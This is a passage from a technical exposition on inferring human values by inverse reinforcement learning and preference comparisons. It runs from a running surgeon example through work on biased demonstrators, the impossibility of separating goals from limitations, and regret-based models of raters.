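As in cloning, random slips do less harm than systematic errors. If the surgeon occasionally picks up the wrong chart and performs an operation she didn't intend, the learner can account for it with a lower β, though it then needs more records to reach the same certainty. The learner has no parameter for a systematic error, so it attributes the error to her values and becomes more confident in that mistake as it sees more records.

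Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied two sources of systematic error, temptation and false belief. They modelled temptation by dividing a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay in days and k is a constant. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

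In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Evans and colleagues also consider a single person who eats doughnuts at two lunches out of three and takes Beth's detour to the café for the other. A learner with the standard model concludes that this person prefers doughnuts, and it has to treat the detour as noise. When the behavioural model allows for temptation, the learner gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because someone who simply liked doughnuts would have no reason to avoid the shop.

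Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% agreed that the diner preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is hardly distinguishable from an even split. The comparison also tests only whether the model matches human intuition, because the diner is fictional and nobody can ask her what she wanted.

False beliefs create the same difficulty. If Beth's route passes a noodle shop, her walk also fits someone who wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who misjudges how long a paper will take. She may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. With a model that includes only random noise, the learner cannot tell which way to correct.

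Chan and colleagues measured what happens when a learner treats such errors as noise. They simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in small artificial worlds with known rewards. A learner that assumed these people were all Boltzmann-rational did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior beliefs. The learner often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another than when it assumed noise.

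Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about how accurate a behavioural model has to be. The discouraging result is that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half the largest possible. But their proof relies on the person's behaviour differing from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice.

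The second result gives a limit on the error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The left side has the expected squared distance between the inferred reward parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ*. The right side has the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy π* and the assumed one π̃, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which roughly means that a person who already prefers an outcome never switches to another when the preferred outcome becomes more valuable. If this holds, every improvement in the behavioural model tightens the limit on the reward error.

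Hong and colleagues also derive a limit for people with false beliefs about what their actions do. The limit is proportional to the size of the false belief, with a multiplier of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. It may therefore be too loose to be useful for long tasks.

Hong and colleagues tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed they were near-perfect pilots misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the assumed model more like the players' real behaviour, the error shrank steadily, and there was no sign that a small mismatch caused a sudden failure.

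This is reassuring when the error is small, but the error in the surgeon's case is large. Given her true values and the machine's success rates, the model would predict that she performs Y 7% of the time, but she performs it 79% of the time.

### Options the expert never had

Assuming the wrong success rate for the surgeon amounts to assuming the wrong choice set, because the set then includes an option, "X performed well", that she doesn't have. In the randomised trials by Freedman and colleagues, the robot's average loss was 0.23 when its version of the choice set included a better option that the person lacked. The average loss rose to 2.06 when the robot's version also left out some of the things the person could do. Each average comes from only 24 trials, and one trial with a very large loss accounts for half of the second average.

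The omissions matter because a person's choice still counts in favour of her real goal if the robot knows of worse options that she avoided. The surgeon's choice does not count this way. She can perform Y well or X badly, so she sensibly performs Y, but the learner assumes she can perform either one well. It leaves out the worse option she avoided, X done badly, and adds one she lacks, X done well. As a result, the option she chose is the worse of the two the learner considers.

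Freedman and colleagues also prove that some mistakes cancel out. If the person would choose the same thing from either set, and each set is equally likely to be hers or the robot's, the expected loss is zero. The surgeon doesn't meet the first condition, because she would switch to X if she could do it well.

Freedman and colleagues advise erring towards assuming a large choice set, which makes the most harmful kind of mistake rarer. *I Know What You Meant* recommends the opposite. It proposes that robots compare a demonstration only with similar or simpler alternatives, and proves that underestimating a person's choice set has a better worst case than overestimating it. The two results don't formally contradict each other, because Freedman and colleagues looked at averages over randomly drawn sets. But for experts with limited skill, assuming a small choice set looks safer. Adding "X performed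 badly" to the learner's list would not help the surgeon, because she would still appear to have turned down "X performed well". If the learner instead assumed that she could only do Y, it would learn nothing from her choice, and so nothing false. However, it would also miss the preference of a surgeon who is excellent at X but prefers Y.

A better solution is to find out what the person can do. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, designed a robot that learns a partner's skills and goals together. It splits the forecast in step 2 into two factors:

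P(next situation | action) = Σ P(next situation | outcome) · P(outcome | action)

The sum runs over two outcomes, success and failure. The first factor describes the world and the second describes the person. The robot estimates the second by counting, so if it sees the surgeon succeed at X in 10 of 20 attempts, it will put her success rate near 50%.

Lee and colleagues tested this with 28 people, who each filled a shopping list together with a robot that couldn't see the list. The rules prevented the person from picking up a bottle of cleaning agent, so leaving it on the table didn't mean it was off the list. People could also signal that they wanted an item but were unable to take it. Over the last three of five rounds, people working with a robot that modelled their skills as well as their goals earned significantly more than those working with a robot that modelled only goals. The skill-modelling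 robot also had an incentive to show people its own limits, so the study doesn't isolate the benefit of modelling people's limits.

Counting failures works only if the person attempts things she is bad at. A surgeon who never performs X leaves no failures to count. Some limitations show in other ways. In *More than Irrational*, for example, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) recovered the memory capacity of simulated agents from fewer than 100 steps of a navigation task. They knew what type of limitation to look for because they had built it into the agents, whereas a learner watching a real expert would have to guess.

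### Several imperfect demonstrators

Pooling demonstrations from people with different weaknesses is not enough for a learner to see past those weaknesses. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, prove that standard IRL on pooled records produces a policy whose score is the average of the demonstrators' scores, much as the ideal clone's is. Their method instead estimates how good each demonstrator is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) present methods that start from a known limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible performance.

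| Method | What the learner must know in advance | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Beliaev and Pedarsani | Who gave which demonstration | The true reward is among the best-fitting answers, but the learner may settle on another |
| Poiani and colleagues | Which demonstrator is optimal, and a limit on every other one's shortfall | With enough samples, an accurate estimate of the set of rewards that fit everyone's behaviour |
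| Kim and colleagues | A limit on every demonstrator's shortfall | With good enough or varied enough demonstrators, truly optimal behaviour scores close to the best under every remaining reward |

Beliaev and Pedarsani give each demonstrator i her own reliability βᵢ and a bias εᵢ, which shifts the reward she seems to pursue from the shared reward r to r + εᵢ. To a learner that uses the machine's success rates, the surgeon acts as if X were worth 5.85, so her bias on X is −4.15. If her colleagues struggle with other operations, the learner can recognise this bias as hers alone. If they all find X difficult, the learner will probably build the bias into the shared reward, because the practical version of the method penalises large individual biases. Without that penalty, the learner could explain the same records by giving everyone a separate goal, which is why it is not guaranteed to find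 the right one.

In a small gridworld, their method beat standard IRL by 30% on average. But they generated the demonstrators from the same formula the method assumes, which gives it an advantage. They also combined an expert program's play of the video game Space Invaders with recordings of people playing it. On the combined data, the method scored 910, compared with 755 for the same algorithm without estimates of expertise. The human recordings differed from the simulator in colour and timing, so the result is weak evidence about skill.

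A second surgeon helps illustrate the method of Poiani and colleagues. Suppose a master surgeon has the machine's success rates and performs X. Then 0.95x ≥ 0.98y, and with y fixed at 7, x must be at least 7.2. Her choice sets no upper limit on x, since she would also perform X if it were worth a thousand. The first surgeon, who is less skilled, always performs Y. If the learner knows that by the machine's odds this falls at most 2.64 short of the best choice, then 0.95x − 6.86 ≤ 2.64, so x is at most 10. Poiani and colleagues show that an extra demonstrator helps in this way only if she behaves differently from the optimal one, and that she helps most if the limit on her shortfall is tight.

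Kim and colleagues' method doesn't need the master. It keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator k has a shortfall of at most her limit εₖ. Suppose a second flawed surgeon, who performs X and falls at most 0.5 short, replaces the master. Her choice implies that x is at least 6.7, so the two surgeons' choices together place x between 6.7 and 10. Neither surgeon has to be optimal, and adding another demonstrator can narrow the range but not widen it.

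Their first guarantee applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The second requires that, for every seriously wrong reward function, at least one demonstrator's behaviour rules it out, but none of the demonstrators has to be near-optimal. A demonstrator's behaviour can rule out such a function only if the limit on her shortfall is close to her actual shortfall.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far truly optimal behaviour fell short under the inferred reward. The shortfall was 0.39 with one demonstrator and 0.04 with all 20. Standard IRL stayed near 0.55 throughout because it fitted the average of demonstrators who each did not know 19 of the shortcuts. In a second test, five demonstrators each could use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned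 from them to score solutions. With all five demonstrators, the model scored the correct solution above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Standard IRL averaged 32% across all the numbers of demonstrators tested, which is worse than guessing.

The reward functions that the demonstrations don't rule out can still include useless ones. A reward function that gives every action the same value makes all behavior optimal, so no demonstration can rule it out. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the remaining reward function that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor policy.

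A more basic difficulty is knowing how to set the limits. If the learner takes the first surgeon to be perfect and sets her limit to zero, it concludes that X is worth at most 7.2, which is the original mistake. If it sets the limit too high, it can infer almost nothing from her choice. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown limits as settings to tune, starting loose and tightening them while checking performance. But a shortfall is measured in the rewards that the learner is trying to discover. To know that the surgeon falls 2.64 short, someone must already know that a successful X is worth 10. Ranking the demonstrations from worst to best requires less knowledge, though whoever ranks them must still be able to recognise good work.

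## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from limitations

Each way of inferring the surgeon's values relied on outside knowledge about her, such as her success rates, her reliability or how far she falls short of the best choice. A learner needs some such knowledge because it cannot work out both her goals and her limitations just by watching her, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

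### Five explanations of one surgeon

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function. The planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it covers everything that stands between what she wants and what she does, including her skill, her false beliefs and her habits. A learner's behavioural model is its guess at p. If the learner observes the policy π, a pair is a possible explanation whenever

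p(R) = π

A learner that knows the person's policy π completely, and so can predict what they would do in any situation, still can't rule out any reward function. For every reward function R, there is a planner that returns π whatever reward it is given, and this planner paired with R fits the behaviour perfectly.

If the surgeon always performs Y, at least five explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | What the machine would do with this reward function |
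|---|---|---|---|
| Limited skill (the truth) | Successful X worth 10, successful Y worth 7 | Picks the better operation, given her success rates | Perform X |
| Habit | Everything worth 0 | Performs Y whatever the rewards are | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Love of Y | 1 for performing Y, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest immediate reward | Perform Y, whether or not it helps |
| Hatred of Y | −1 for performing Y, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Anything except Y |
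| The truth reversed | Successful X worth −10, successful Y worth −7 | Picks the worse operation, given her success rates | Try to fail |

All five explanations predict the same operations, in every hospital and for every patient, so more observation cannot separate them. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which choices are best, and a learner can often work out what a perfectly rational person wants by watching her in many environments.

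A learner that doesn't know which reward function is right might try to hedge. Armstrong and Mindermann show how little this achieves by applying a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals. The regret Reg(ρ, R) is how much reward the learner loses under R by following policy ρ instead of the best one. For any policy ρ,

max Reg(ρ, R) ≥ ½ · max Reg(ρ′, R)

where the left side takes the worst case over all reward functions, and the right side takes it over all policies ρ′ as well. Imagine two buttons, one worth 1 and the other −1, with nothing to indicate which is which. The largest possible regret is 2, from pressing the wrong one. A learner that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1, and any other rule does worse if the button it favours is the bad one. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that a learner would typically lose this much.

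### Why simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule doesn't remove the explanations in the table that look contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A learner that follows Occam's razor gives a higher prior probability to pairs with shorter programs.

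A program can recover the behaviour from any pair that fits by applying p to R, which takes hardly any code. No such pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. But three of the surgeon's explanations consist of little more than that description:

- Habit is the description of her behaviour plus a reward of zero for everything.
- Love of Y gives a reward of 1 to whatever the description has her do, and adds a planner that picks the highest immediate reward.
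- Hatred of Y does the same with both signs reversed.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. If (p₀, R₀) is one of them, then for every pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour,

K(p₀, R₀) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the small amount of code that the extra steps take. The reversed truth need not be among the shortest explanations, but it is about as short as the truth, because it only adds two minus signs. Code that searches for the lowest number is no longer than code that searches for the highest. Simplicity therefore gives no good reason to think that the surgeon wants her operations to succeed.

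Showing that the true explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones is harder, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. Their main reason is that a true account of someone's planner has to specify the size of each of her biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of behaviour would include the prices people pay, but not how much of each price is a mistake.

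The shortest description of the surgeon's behaviour may derive it from her real goals and limitations. The habit explanation would then be the true one with extra code added. Even so, the true explanation would be shorter by at most c, and it would still be hard to tell from its reverse.

The argument also depends on the programming language used to measure length. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the surgeon's true planner and reward function, and every other pair takes a million characters. A learner using Occam's razor would then choose the true pair, but only because the designer already knew it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which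 steps such as applying a planner or reversing a sign add at most c to the length. There is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language, though ordinary programming languages seem to meet this condition.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the habit explanation, because running a habit takes no longer than producing the behaviour. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a mixture, such as habit in half of all situations and love of Y in the rest.

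### Where the missing assumption can come from

People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

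A learner can also use such assumptions, and its designers can state them openly. The Boltzmann-rational model is one example. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues instead assume that people plan with limited effort, act on the plan and then plan again. Their learner can infer a person's goal even from a plan that fails.

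A learner could also examine how a person reaches her decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want to win money, having worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, having concluded from his confidence that he is ahead. If Alice were a computer program, the learner could read her code to see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. This works only if the variable named after the cards really represents the cards, and what the parts of a human brain represent is much harder to establish.

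More data would not supply the assumption needed to separate goals from limitations. Paul Christiano argued this in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. This learner could predict the person perfectly, but acting on those predictions would only reproduce her behaviour, mistakes included. To do better than she does, it needs a model of error that identifies which parts of her behaviour to discard. Engineers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but that cannot help here because the predictions are already perfect. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, similarly distinguishes between attributing preferences to people to predict their behaviour and doing so to satisfy those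 preferences.

Christiano thinks a model of human error is probably no easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people can behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doubts this extends to designing a city or running a company.

### Learning a person's biases

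If a learner is given a person's goals in some tasks, it can estimate her limitations there and use those estimates in tasks where her goals are unknown. Suppose the surgeon practises on a simulator that awards points, and tries to score as many as she can. When a success at either operation earns 10 points, she performs Y. As the designers raise the points for X, she switches once a successful X earns more than 18, because 0.5 × 18 = 0.9 × 10. From the switch, the learner can infer that she is 1.8 times as likely to succeed at Y as at X. When she performs Y on real patients, it correctly concludes that she values a successful X at most 1.8 times as much as a successful Y. This works only if her skills are the same in the operating theatre as on the simulator, and if she cares only about points while she practises.

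Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated people moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were perfect planners. Others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, took detours to avoid it, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of these six types also had a noisy version.

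A neural network served as the planner. In one method, the researchers trained it on 7,000 grids with known rewards and then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second method, which used no known rewards, started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together until they fitted the demonstrator's behaviour. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing it.

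| What the learner assumed about the planner | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over all 12 demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 67% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
| Learned, with no starting point | 3% |

The last figure is what we would expect from the impossibility theorem. When the learner could choose both halves of each pair freely, it found pairs that fitted the behaviour but had almost nothing to do with the goal. Known rewards helped most with the noisy demonstrators who struggled with temptation, for whom the first method scored about 99%, compared with about 76% when assuming Boltzmann rationality.

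However, the network was an imprecise planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect choices, the score for a perfect demonstrator rose from about 87% to 98%. The exact calculation also did better on every biased demonstrator without noise. They concluded that the network's imprecision lowered scores by more than learning the biases raised them. Their full results favour learning more than this suggests, because the exact calculation scored below 10% on two of the noisy demonstrators and averaged only 72% overall. But all the demonstrators were simulated, and each kept the same bias in every grid. Real people may well have different biases in different tasks.

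A bias can even help a learner that has modelled it correctly, as with the short-sighted driver whose manoeuvres gave away how much he cared about speed. Chan and colleagues measure this by the mutual information

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

which is how much seeing the policy π reduces the uncertainty H about the reward parameters θ. Suppose someone is standing beside a dangerous hole, with one reward above her and another below. A rational person backs away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so her direction shows which she prefers.

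In 20 randomly generated worlds, Chan and colleagues compared rational behaviour with eight kinds of noise or bias. With enough data, seven of the eight were, at some strength, more informative than rational behaviour, and optimism was the most informative. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating tasks to robots.

### How accurate the assumption has to be

No behavioural model of a real person will be exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a complete model would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. In practice, it matters more whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function.

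Let f be the behavioural model that the learner assumes and g the one that really describes the person. Each turns a reward function into a policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε. Whatever reward function the learner infers is therefore close to the true one.
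2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then the distance is also at most ε, so the learner would do equally well if its model were correct.
3. f can produce every policy that g can, so the learner never sees behaviour that its model treats as impossible.
4. f and g are different.

In the main results, the distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the distance is small, pursuing one reward function instead of the other cannot lose much.

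Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a Boltzmann-rational learner with the wrong noise parameter β still ranks all policies correctly if the rest of its model is right. The learner also identifies the best policies when the demonstrator takes the best actions most often and every other action occasionally. A learner that assumes perfect choices is not robust to such errors.

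This is consistent with the surgeon's case, where a wrong β moved the inferred value of X from 10 to 7.4 or 11.3. The theorem covers only rankings based on her own success rates, and at any of these values Y is still the better operation when she performs it. The machine has different success rates, and Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee the right ranking after such a change, even if the model of the person is perfect.

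An error in the discount factor is more serious. Suppose a woman can walk straight home, which is worth 1 to her, or go by way of a shop, which is worth nothing. She multiplies rewards on the second leg of the journey by 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.89. It might infer a reward function that gives −890 for entering the shop and +1,000 for leaving it:

| | Straight home | By way of the shop |
|---|---|---|
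| Her true reward function | 1 | 0 |
| Inferred function, discount factor 0.89 | 1 | −890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0 |
| Inferred function, discount factor 0.90 | 1 | −890 + 0.90 × 1,000 = 10 |

With a discount factor of 0.89, the inferred reward function gives both routes the same values as the true one, so it fits her behaviour perfectly. With her real discount factor, it favours the shop. An even smaller error would have the same effect if the two rewards were larger. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all the standard models, any error in the discount factor rules out a guarantee below 0.5 unless actions don't affect what happens next. The inferred reward function may then be no closer to the true one than an unrelated function.

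They prove the same for any error about the dynamics, meaning what each action leads to, which includes the surgeon's success rates. Small errors in the observed behaviour can also mislead a learner. Someone who very slightly prefers X chooses almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers Y, even though their reward functions rank X and Y in opposite order.

These are worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. The shop example needs two huge rewards that almost cancel, which a learner restricted to plausible reward functions might never consider. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such restrictions could avoid some of their negative results. In Hong and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiment, the error in the inferred goal shrank steadily as the model improved. A nearly correct model may therefore often work well, though this is not guaranteed.

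### Asking instead of watching

Asking the surgeon what she values does not solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. Christiano's complete table already included everything the person would say. If she says she prefers one result to another, her answer also fits a planner that makes her always name the result she likes less. Chan and colleagues note that researchers who asked people to report their reward functions would still have to assume how biases affect the reports. People's assessments of their own values can also change with the order of the questions, according to research that Armstrong and Mindermann cite.

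Interpreting evaluative signals therefore also requires an assumption, but it can be a weaker one. To interpret the surgeon's choice of operation, the learner needs to know her success rate at each and, in longer tasks, her discount factor. When she compares two finished results, there are no dynamics or delays for the learner to get wrong. It only has to assume that, more often than not, she picks the result she values more. This assumption rules out the surgeon who always names the worse result, and it doesn't require measuring a surgeon's skill.

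The machine needs to know whether a successful X is worth more than 1.03 times a successful Y, and watching the surgeon perform Y could not settle that. Her comparison shows that X is worth more than Y, so the decision remains open only if the true ratio lies between 1 and 1.03.

Measuring how strongly she prefers it would take a stronger assumption, because the answer again depends on β. If she prefers the result of X 95% of the time, the gap in value is about 3 when β is 1, but only about 1.5 when β is 2. Either gap would justify performing X.

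## Comparisons that judge decisions instead of results

The surgeon's comparison was easy to interpret because both operations were over. But researchers who train robots and game-playing programs usually show raters short clips that stop before the task is finished, and ask which clip is better. A rater can answer based only on what happened in each clip, or she can consider whether the agent was making good decisions. Her view of a decision depends on what she expects to follow it, so her answer can again reflect her own skill.

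### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The training data consist of pairs of clips, each with a record of which one the rater preferred. The reward model is usually a neural network that gives a number to every step, meaning an action taken in a particular situation. To predict a rater's choice, engineers add up the numbers in each clip to get totals S₁ and S₂, and compute

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(S₂ − S₁))

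This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β set to 1. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log P over the choices raters made. If the totals are 3 and 1, the model gives clip 1 an 88% chance. The loss is 0.13 if the rater preferred clip 1 and 2.13 if she preferred clip 2. The gradient on the totals is about seven times as large for the unexpected choice as for the expected one. Chatbots are a simpler case because their reward models give one score to each whole answer, as *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes, so there is nothing to add up.

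The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. If the two clips are equally long, adding 5 to the number for every step leaves that difference unchanged, so comparisons of such clips cannot show whether a typical step is good or bad.

The procedure finds numbers that predict what raters choose. Whether those numbers are rewards depends on how the raters chose. Most existing work assumes that they add up the reward inside each clip, according to *SP3O* (2026), which proposes an alternative. Researchers call this sum the clip's partial return.

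### Two clips with the same return

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a simple case where the assumption looks wrong. An agent on a grid receives a reward of −1 for every move until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two moves away from the goal, and another shows two moves towards it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will split evenly. Most people would surely prefer the clip in which the agent approaches the goal.

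Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available. They call the total shortfall the clip's regret:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

The sum runs over the steps in the clip. V*(s) is the expected reward from following an optimal policy from situation s, and Q*(s, a) is the expected reward from first taking action a and then following an optimal policy. Suppose the agent starts five moves from the goal, so V* is −5. A move in the wrong direction earns a reward of −1 and leaves the agent six moves from the goal, so Q* is −7 and the regret is 2. A second wrong move adds another 2. The clip that leads away from the goal has a regret of 4 and the other has a regret of 0, so the Boltzmann rule now predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the agent that approaches the goal.

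Each term in the sum is the negative of the optimal policy's advantage, A*(s, a). An optimal policy takes only the best actions, so the average value of its actions in a state equals the value of the best action there. A* is therefore zero for a best action and negative for every other action.

The two models also treat luck differently. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. The same thing happens if the surgeon watches one clip of a successful X and one of a successful Y. She prefers X if she compares the results, but Y if she compares the decisions with her own success rates in mind, so only the label based on results reflects what she values.

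There is still a good argument for having raters judge decisions. Imagine a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. A rater who compares results without error will rank the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. A rater who knows the odds and compares the decisions would reveal whether it is. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, and that comparisons based on partial return sometimes don't.

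### How people judged a delivery van

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people online and taught them to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the score, and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. Each move subtracted 1, or 2 on brick, and the grid also had coins and roadblocks. The participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each three moves long. The researchers discarded the data of 58 people who did poorly on a test of the rules and of another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

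Since the researchers had set the rewards themselves, they could calculate every clip's partial return and regret and check how well each predicted the choices:

| Model of the raters | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

The last model has separate weights for the value of the situation where the clip starts, the reward collected during it and the value of the situation where it ends. The weights would be 0, 1 and 0 for raters who followed partial return, and −1, 1 and 1 for raters who followed regret. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. Raters cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the reward it collected on the way, but they adjusted for where it started only about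 half as much as they would have if they had followed regret.

So regret describes these raters better than partial return does, though neither predicts individual choices well. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary clips. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) mainly studied how to train raters to follow a chosen model, but their untrained control groups, who were new participants doing similar tasks, also leaned towards regret.

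The choice of model made a larger difference to the rewards that a learner inferred. With the first 1,437 comparisons, a learner that assumed partial return scored −12.7 at driving a van, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1. A learner that assumed regret scored 0.999. The likely reason is that most of these comparisons could not show whether an extra move was good or bad, and if the learner wrongly rewards moving, the van can earn more by continuing to drive than by arriving. The researchers fixed this by adding other kinds of pairs, including some with clips that end early. With the full dataset both learners drove almost perfectly, though the one that assumed regret more often did well with fewer comparisons.

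### An advantage mistaken for a reward

If raters judge decisions, engineers who assume partial return are fitting the wrong model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that the numbers these engineers fit are values of A*, not rewards. The fitting procedure gives each step whatever number best predicts the rater's choices, and a rater who follows the regret model prefers the clip with the higher total of A*. The engineers then treat these numbers as rewards and train an agent to maximize their total.

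With exact values of A*, this mistake does not harm the final policy. The best action in every situation scores zero and all others score less, so no course of action can total more than zero. An agent reaches zero only by taking a best action at every step, and those actions are also best under the true reward function. Learning may even become easier. In chess, for example, A* penalises a blunder immediately, while the true reward comes at the end of the game. In tests on 100 grids, agents learned faster from A* than from the true rewards. They could also have skipped this training and taken the highest-scoring action each time.

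Estimates of A* are never exact, however, and comparisons of equally long clips cannot show whether the estimates are all too high or too low by the same amount. On the grid where every move has a reward of −1, a move towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a move away has −2. Suppose the learned numbers are all 1.5 too high, at +1.5 and −0.5. A move away and a move back then add up to +1, so an agent that maximises its total will pace back and forth forever. An agent that takes the action with the highest number at each step will still walk straight to the goal. If the numbers are too low, every loop loses reward, and an agent that maximises its total will finish as quickly as it can, even when it ought to continue the task.

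Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the learned numbers in 1,080 runs on small grids with simulated raters. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, they correctly predicted the better method from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal. Including steps after the end of the task, with their reward fixed at zero, brought the numbers closer to the right level but didn't completely fix the problem. They conclude that the mistake is not ruinous on average, which may explain why the usual method works so well in practice. They still advise against relying on that method because it can arbitrarily bias an agent toward finishing tasks or toward avoiding finishing them.

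Advantages are also less useful than rewards when circumstances change. If a road closes, an agent that has learned that each move has a reward of −1 can plan a new route. An agent that has learned only the old advantages will still give the move towards the closed road a perfect score. Knox and colleagues mention changed dynamics as a reason to want a true reward function, though they did not test this. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give a similar example from chess. A rater may often prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen, but only because she expects this to help win the game, so a learner should not conclude that she values captured queens for their own sake.

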